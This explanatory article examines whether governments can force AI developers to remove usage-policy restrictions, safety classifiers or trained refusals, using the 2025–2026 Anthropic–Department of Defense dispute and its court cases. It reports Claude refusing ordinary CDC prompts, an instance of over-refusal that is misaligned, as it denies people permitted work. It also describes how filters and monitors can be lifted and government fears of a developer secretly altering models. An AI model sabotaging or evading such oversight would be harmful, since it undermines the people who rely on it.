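# Whether governments can compel AI developers to remove use restrictions or safety features

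## What are use restrictions and safety features, and what would removing them take?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, limit what their customers can do with them. A use restriction is a term, usually in a contract or usage policy, that forbids certain uses of the developer's model. A safety feature is a limit built into the product, such as a refusal trained into the model or a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. A working safety feature prevents the use, while a customer can break a use restriction and face the consequences later, if anyone finds out.

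Governments buy these models too, and sometimes want uses that the developer forbids. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) began pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. By March 2026 the two sides were in court.

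The limits in that dispute were clauses in an agreement, though accounts of it often blur this. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of one of the two lawsuits, describes the company's "refusal to remove safety limitations from Claude", which suggests that engineers would have to change code. Whether a limit is in a contract or in the model matters for what a government can compel, because asking a company to delete a clause is very different from asking it to rebuild a model.

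The fullest public description of Claude's limits is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the other lawsuit. Most of its technical facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He has a stake in the outcome, but the government had every reason to attack his account and offered no evidence against it. Its lawyers also relied on his description of the department's testing when that helped them.

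The court listed three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that the customer accepts. Some of these protections also exist in Claude Gov, the versions that Anthropic makes for national security customers.

### Striking a clause

The usage policy is the easiest layer to remove. Under it, customers agree not to use Claude for certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The developer drafts the policy, and the customer accepts it, negotiates over it or chooses another supplier. After delivery, the developer can complain, end the agreement or sue, like any party to a contract, but only if it learns of the breach.

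The parties remove a use restriction by deleting the clause from their contract, which doesn't change the model or how it responds to prompts. The Department of Defense wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, a term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits (officials also wrote "all lawful uses" and "all lawful purposes").

Developers already vary these terms by customer. The department used Claude through other companies' platforms, and by January 2026 the policy for those companies had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The less restrictive policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

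Removing a clause also does not improve the model's abilities. Anthropic argued for keeping the ban on lethal autonomous warfare in part because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for that use, given the consequences of a mistake. If the company was right, removing the ban would have allowed the department to use Claude for a task it could not yet do reliably.

### Switching off a filter

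Commercial Claude also has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Such a filter is generally separate software that runs alongside the model, so whoever controls the servers tends to control the filter. A developer that hosts the service can tighten or loosen the filter at any time, but it loses that ability once a customer runs the model on systems the developer cannot reach.

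Two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show that a filter can be removed without changing the underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch post and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The difference is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic describes as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead, and the user gets a notice.

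Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filter lifted, and Anthropic charges the same price for both. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of researchers access to Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. The company can therefore remove safeguards for a single subject and a single group of customers without training anything new.

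Removing filters can be easy and still have a large effect. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions were unaffected by the filters, and in those sessions a customer would notice practically no difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The difference is enormous on offensive cyber tasks. In the company's tests, which did not involve attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. These figures come from the seller, but they are consistent with its practice of selling the unfiltered product only to customers it has selected.

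Lifting a filter does not change the model's training. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and expected similar results for Fable 5 because the two share the same underlying model. A Mythos 5 customer can therefore still run into refusals that come from training.

### Training a new model

Training is the layer that would be hardest for a government to have removed. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic uses part of this process to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. The resulting tendency is spread through the whole model, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a line of code. Models also sometimes respond in ways their developers did not intend, so a trained refusal can appear where nobody wants it or fail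 to appear where somebody does.

The developer has full control of this layer before delivery. Afterwards it does not need to enforce anything, because the trained behaviour is part of the model, but it also cannot change that behaviour remotely. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it without the original developer's consent.

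Trained behaviour can differ between products, just as contract terms can. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and conduct it wants Claude to have. The document encourages Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. However, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critical essay by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026), points out that the constitution covers only the mainline, general-access models. Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

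Abiri objects that the ethical apparatus is missing where it matters most. A developer that already trains different models for different buyers may agree to change trained behaviour for a government customer as ordinary business, without a court order. Abiri also described the constraints that held the department back in the February 2026 dispute as "contractual, not constitutional", and the court later took the same view of the facts.

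### What Anthropic can and cannot do to Claude Gov

The Department of Defense has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Claude Gov differs most from the commercial product in the middle layer. Commercial Claude has safeguards there that can intervene, while Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything or alter the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

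The company also cannot see the prompts. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. A military customer that keeps its prompts secret is in effect asking for a product without that protection, which the department had in Claude Gov.

Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a prime contractor. A deployed model does not degrade or change by itself, and the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, in the words of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. When Anthropic offers a new version, the department and outside cloud providers test it before anyone uses it in operations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with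 that of earlier baselines and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and the department decides when a new model goes in.

The remaining restriction was the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude. No filter would have stopped an analyst from using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans. Claude Gov's training might have led it to refuse, though the public record is much less clear about what Anthropic trained it to refuse. The department therefore wanted Anthropic to release it from a contractual promise, which is mostly a legal change rather than a technical one.

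The government also worried about future models. A company that cannot access a deployed model still trains the next one, and could in principle train in a limit that its customer has rejected as a contract term. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May 2026, the appeals judge Gregory Katsas set aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and turned to the model's unpredictability. In September he wrote for a divided panel that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The California judge thought the department's testing and its control over new versions were enough to address that fear, at least without some specific reason to expect sabotage. She accepted,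 though, that many defence IT vendors could add unwanted functions without being detected if they tried.

### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, because the CDC was using the general commercial model, with limits suited to the general public. The agency could have had a version tailored to government work. To its staff, such refusals could easily have looked like a decision by Anthropic about what the CDC might study.

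Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to fix it. Government lawyers still brought up the episode repeatedly in a lawsuit otherwise about contract terms and trust. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

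The CDC researchers' prompts failed because the product itself blocked them, so they would still have failed under a contract with an "any lawful use" clause. At the Department of Defense, the restriction was in the contract, and the model could process requests that the contract prohibited.

### Four things a state can do

A government that dislikes a developer's limits can decline to buy, in which case the developer loses the sale but keeps its limits. Nobody in the Anthropic litigation denied that the government has this choice. The California court described the department as free to choose its AI vendor. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges the government can choose not to buy the model if it does not meet its needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered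 to help the department move off Claude.

The government can also refuse to buy except on its own terms. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This puts real pressure on a company with a lot of government business, such as Anthropic, which had won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. But the company can still refuse the terms and lose only the business it turned down.

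A government can go beyond declining to buy and penalise a developer that refuses to remove restrictions. Anthropic's penalty was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds. The designation also bars the developer as a subcontractor, so it loses sales it would have made through other firms. Hegseth went further and publicly told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, which government lawyers later conceded no statute allowed. The California court set aside one designation, and the appeals panel in Washington upheld another made under a different statute. A penalty doesn't itself change the product, so a company willing to accept the penalty can keep its restrictions, as Anthropic did.

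Ordering a company to perform takes that choice away. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other business. Three days later Hegseth announced the designation instead.

What such an order would require depends on which layer it targets. An order to lift restrictions in Claude Gov's usage policy would make Anthropic supply an existing model on terms it had rejected. An order to remove a filter like the ones on Fable 5 would make the company deliver a version with the filter off, as it already does for customers it trusts. An order to remove a trained refusal would require Anthropic's engineers to train a new model. That would be compelled technical assistance, a legal order that a company write, change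 or disable software to help the state.

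## What happened between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense?

For about two years, the Department of Defense used Claude under Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and did not treat the bans as a security risk. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave weight to that history when she ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. Her order is also the most useful record of the dispute because it includes a detailed chronology that neither side contests, except where she notes otherwise.

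### From the first contracts to the demand for "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. The July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years and bring AI into work across the department. A month later the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three of its branches. Claude was the first model on the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

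The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dates this demand to September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In January, Hegseth made the same clause standard for all the department's AI contracts.

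Anthropic gave way on most of its restrictions but not on the two bans. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the bans by email and exchanged draft clauses.

The emails became public on 30 June 2026. In excerpts quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei kept repeating the same two limits, and complained that one of the department's drafts seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Lin nevertheless described the private talks as consistently respectful, and both men were still exchanging contract language after relations had publicly broken down.

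### Why Anthropic kept two restrictions

Amodei's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mostly about Claude's reliability. In a 15 January email, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. A manufacturer is well placed to argue this because it has usually seen its product fail in ways the customer hasn't.

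Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. Anthropic believed that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei pointed out to Michael that US law does permit domestic surveillance. If the law is out of date, a promise to stay within it protects people less than it appears to. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

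The legal objection is more open to the criticism that a company is making policy, because Congress normally decides whether a surveillance law needs updating. Anthropic's best reply is that it was limiting only its own product. The government could still do whatever the law allowed with another supplier's model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

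### Why the department wanted no exceptions

In the department's view, the law sets the limits on military operations, and the President and the military decide what to do within those limits. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions, it holds, gains a veto over lawful operations without being accountable to voters. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

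This argument gets stronger as the military depends more on a product. A defence official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses. Officers planning an operation around Claude need to know beforehand that they can use it, and people can disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department in court, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeping control over lawful military uses.

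The department also pointed to two incidents, and the two sides describe both of them differently.

One was a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin treated it as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both accounts could be true. A phone call would have let the department do more than the contract allowed, but the operation would have had to wait for a company executive's approval, which is a poor arrangement in an emergency.

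The other incident followed a military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or its morality. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the department, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

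The judges on the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit who ruled for the department in September were more troubled by the episode. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that they saw a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, and that this dispute had left the department unsure how the model would perform. But Michael himself had written that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If he was right, the incident is better evidence that Anthropic's questions alarmed the department than that the restrictions hindered its operations.

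### The ultimatum of 24 February

By February the argument was public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth, referring to the Anthropic talks, had said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

In mid-February Axios reported that the department was threatening to stop working with Anthropic. For unclassified work with the department, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. An official claimed that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. On 15 February Amodei was still trying to clarify Anthropic's position, and wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten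 lost" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. Heck later described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not call Anthropic's models unsafe or insecure.

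He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01 p.m. in press reports) to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would do one of two things:

- He would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other federal agency.
- He might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

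Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated his company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. The two can be partly reconciled, since a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about a supplier it distrusts. But it is hard to see why the department would force a company to supply more of a model it feared the company might sabotage.

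OpenAI was already negotiating a replacement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Michael on 25 February, and within a day they had a rough framework, according to *New York Times* reporting that The Decoder summarised. OpenAI gave up use restrictions by accepting "all lawful purposes", but kept the right to build technical guardrails based on its own safety principles.

OpenAI also argued that its models would run only in the cloud and so could not be used in autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the weapon itself. Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and thought it inadequate.

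The department sent Anthropic what it called its final offer overnight on 25–26 February. The company replied that the new wording made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he said that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values, and that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably. He concluded that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Michael responded on X by calling him "a liar" with a "God complex", Fortune (2026) reported.

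### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to force the military to obey its terms of service. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

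Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep supplying the department for up to six months. It later argued in court that this was contradictory, since the department was requiring it to keep providing Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

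Agencies began to comply that Friday, before the department had made the formal findings for a designation. The General Services Administration suspended access to Anthropic's models on its AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use of the company's products. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

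Amodei worsened his position with an internal memo written within hours of the break. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying. He also told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its red lines. The memo leaked, and Amodei apologised "for the tone", according to Fortune (2026).

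Michael later cited the memo in court as evidence against the company. But the government's own index dates the article that published the memo to 4 March, a day after the department completed the designation. Lin found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the memo when they made their decision.

### The designations and the email of 4 March

Michael set out the formal case against Anthropic in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March. He argued that the risk had grown in steps. In his account, Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, and then asked for an approval role in operations. It used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat. The government largely dropped this claim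 after the company showed that it had no access to deployed models.

On 3 March Hegseth made two designations, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a statute specific to the Defense Department, and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found under Section 4713 that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available and that an urgent national security interest required immediate action.

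The designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. The one under Section 3252, for example, kept Anthropic out of procurements involving national security systems but did not stop defence contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it did not receive the written determination behind the Section 4713 designation until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

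On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here", he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The government told Lin that the email helped its case, because a department determined to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that officials might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic once they had punished it in public.

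On a reading kinder to the department, the danger was a supplier that withheld permission for lawful operations. A signed contract would have removed that danger, so it made sense to keep negotiating. But the government undercut this explanation in the California case by telling the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract allowed. Anthropic's acceptance of the department's terms would not have removed that fear.

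The remaining disagreement is about motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic in the meantime. In April the company briefed agencies on its new Mythos model, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

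### Where the cases stand

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. Lin's court heard the challenge to the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post, and the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the Section 4713 designation.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court covering California, but both sides asked to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026). It is unclear whether the government has separately appealed the August judgment. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven Smart System, a military platform made by Palantir.

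The main court steps in 2026 were:

- **26 March:** Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Defence contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the department, though they could use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* explained.
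- **27 August:** Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the Section 3252 designation. She refused the government's request for a seven-day stay.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit.
- **18 November:** The government urged the full court to refuse, as reported by Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending in late November.

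## May a developer refuse to sell its product for certain uses?

Neither court held that Anthropic had to sell Claude for every lawful use. They disagreed about what the government could do to the company after it refused.

Groups on the left and the right have defended the refusal itself. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026) that setting terms for one's own products is "supposed to be legal for businesses in America". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, took a similar view in an amicus brief to the D.C. Circuit (a filing by an outsider with an interest in the case).

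### The free-enterprise argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A firm may choose what it sells and to whom.
2. A sale for limited uses is a smaller sale than one for all uses, and the buyer can turn it down.
3. A buyer has no claim to uses it hasn't bought.

If all three are true, a developer that refuses a use takes nothing the buyer was owed.

Few people dispute that a firm may choose its products and customers. Even Anthropic's critics accept that it could have stayed out of military work altogether.

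The idea of a "smaller sale" is less obvious for software. A customer allowed to use Claude only for intelligence analysis could receive the same files as one also allowed to use it for autonomous weapons, and the restriction saves the developer no money. But the customer is buying permission as well as files, and the developer can have good reasons to sell less permission. Sellers of many other goods also limit how buyers may use them.

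Whether a developer owes a buyer a particular use depends on what the buyer has already bought. The Department of Defense's terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so in autumn 2025 it was asking for more than it had bought. This argument would not protect a developer that sold a use and then withdrew it halfway through the contract.

The judges who ruled for the department had a similar worry. Judge Katsas wrote that the department feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). If Anthropic secretly trained the next Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, it would break a promise, and its freedom to choose customers would be no defence.

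Under this argument, the buyer may also end the deal. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation said that the state has no duty to fund any particular business model, and that an agency must "consider the ethical boundaries that a particular vendor might place" on its product. In its view, the department could lawfully have ended Anthropic's contract. According to the Center for American Progress, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also thought that cancelling the contract would be the normal response if the two sides could not agree. Anthropic would have lost money and some prestige but stayed in business.

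### Colgate and the freedom to choose customers

The best-known American statement of a company's freedom to refuse a sale comes from United States v. Colgate & Co. (1919). Colgate told dealers what prices to charge and refused to supply those who charged less. The government prosecuted it under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and lost.

The Supreme Court said the Act did not stop a private business from using "his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal", and that a seller may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. A usage policy similarly tells customers in advance which uses the developer won't supply.

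Colgate gives a developer limited protection. The Court was interpreting an antitrust statute and did not create a constitutional right to refuse customers. Congress can therefore limit a seller's freedom to refuse, as it did for defence orders in the Defense Production Act. The Court also made an exception for sellers trying to create or keep a monopoly.

Later courts read Colgate narrowly too. It protects a seller that announces its terms and refuses to deal with anyone who ignores them, but a seller that gets customers to agree to restrictions has to satisfy the ordinary antitrust rules. A usage policy is an agreement of this kind, but courts judge most such restrictions by their effect on competition, and it is hard to see how a developer's ban on using its product for mass surveillance would harm competition between AI companies.

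### Duties to serve

US law requires some businesses to serve customers they would rather turn away. These duties have three main sources, and none seems to apply to Anthropic's refusal.

**Anti-discrimination law.** The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hotels, restaurants and similar businesses to turn people away because of race, colour, religion or national origin. An older statute forbids racial discrimination in contracts generally. These laws concern refusals based on who the customer is, whereas Anthropic was willing to sell to the Department of Defense for many purposes and objected to two uses. The answer could differ if a developer refused to serve Republicans, because a few places, including Washington, D.C., also protect political affiliation.

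Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, have traditionally had to serve anyone on reasonable terms. A business usually has this duty if it offers its service to everyone without distinction, or if a statute classifies it as a common carrier. AI developers don't make such an offer, because customers must first accept a usage policy.

A legislature could try to turn AI developers into common carriers. Texas tried something similar with large social media platforms in 2021, and in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds can be protected speech. Nobody knows yet how far that reasoning extends to a language model. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed in the D.C. Circuit, describes Claude as "an expressive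 product" and argues that forcing a contractor to change its message would raise "serious compelled-speech concerns".

Antitrust law occasionally requires a monopolist to do business with a rival. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that ran three of Aspen's four ski mountains and had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Court described that decision as "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability. The duty protects competitors, and the Department of Defense does not compete with Anthropic. Anthropic was also far from a monopolist, since OpenAI, Google and xAI all sold to the department.

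Antitrust law is a bigger threat to developers that refuse together. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), a group of lawyers agreed to take no more court-appointed cases until the District of Columbia raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal, although each lawyer could have refused the work alone. AI companies that agreed to ban autonomous weapons would have a better case because they wouldn't be trying to raise prices, but they would still face a legal risk that a company deciding alone does not.

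### The maker knows how the product fails

Two other arguments for refusing don't depend on the developer owning the product. One is that a developer knows how its own models fail, as Amodei told Michael. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that those failures are more dangerous when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

In a brief, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of fourteen scholars, compared generative models with Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. The risk it accepts comes mostly from traffic, which is unpredictable whoever is driving, whereas part of a generative model's unpredictability comes from the model itself.

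The natural reply is that a developer's knowledge entitles it to warn the customer, who should then decide whether to take the risk. The department tests each new model before using it and knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as what other weapons are available and what happens if nobody fires. A commander might reasonably prefer an unreliable system to no defence.

This reply works best when the customer bears the risk. In lethal autonomous warfare, many of the people at risk are bystanders who did not agree to it. A manufacturer that expects its product to kill some of them by mistake has a reason to refuse to sell it, even if the buyer has seen all the test results.

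The competence argument will no longer apply if models become reliable enough, and Anthropic has never claimed otherwise. It is also weaker for mass surveillance, where Anthropic's main objection was to gaps in the law.

Opponents can also use a developer's warnings about its product against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI. If the technology is that dangerous, a government can argue that it needs more control over the supplier, Anthropic can argue that it needs to be more careful about what it supplies, and both could be right.

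### Refusing to take part

The other argument is that a person may refuse, as a matter of conscience, to help with something he thinks is wrong, even if it is legal. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists wrote that "not every technically feasible or legally permissible use of a tool is therefore appropriate". A buyer who requires an "any lawful use" clause is asking the supplier to set that distinction aside.

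The theologians' objection to autonomous weapons goes further than Anthropic's. Catholic teaching on just war requires a human to judge whether an attack is proportionate and whether its target is a combatant. The theologians consider these judgments matters of practical wisdom, which pattern matching can't replace. They would therefore oppose even a fully autonomous weapon that never made a mistake, while Anthropic objects to using today's models in such weapons.

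They oppose mass surveillance because it intrudes on private relationships and treats people as sources of data. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make decisions. Mass surveillance gives a distant central authority the power to watch and judge everyone.

Someone can support Anthropic without accepting any of this theology if they think people shouldn't have to help with acts they sincerely believe are wrong. US law sometimes protects such refusals. Since 1973, for example, a federal statute has protected many doctors who refuse to perform abortions, which were legal throughout the country when Congress passed it. Doctors needed the statute because there is no general legal right to refuse on grounds of conscience.

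A company also may not have a conscience, since only the people behind it can feel guilt. Anthropic told the California court that giving up its restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its engineers would have to build the product, and some investors chose the company for its principles. A group of such investors supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to Norton Law (2026), the firm that filed their brief. The argument from conscience is more convincing for a company founded around a shared purpose than for a conglomerate whose owners agree on little.

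A company can appeal to conscience only about what it does itself. A pacifist may refuse to fight, but that doesn't entitle him to stop the war. Likewise, Anthropic's conscientious objection gave it no say over what the department did with another supplier's model.

The argument also protects refusals that Anthropic's supporters might hate, such as another developer refusing to let its model help with abortion care or with enforcing environmental law. The Center for American Progress accepted this when it wrote that whether Anthropic "shares one's values is beside the point".

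Anthropic's good motives did not help its case in the D.C. Circuit. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", the Associated Press reported, but held that the relevant statute concerns what Anthropic does rather than why.

### Who should decide how a country uses force?

Many of Anthropic's critics think elected governments should make military decisions without interference from companies. President Trump said in his post of 27 February that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Thayer wanted the terms of war set by "those most accountable to the American people and not by profit-seeking corporations". His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill argued that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure" (O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

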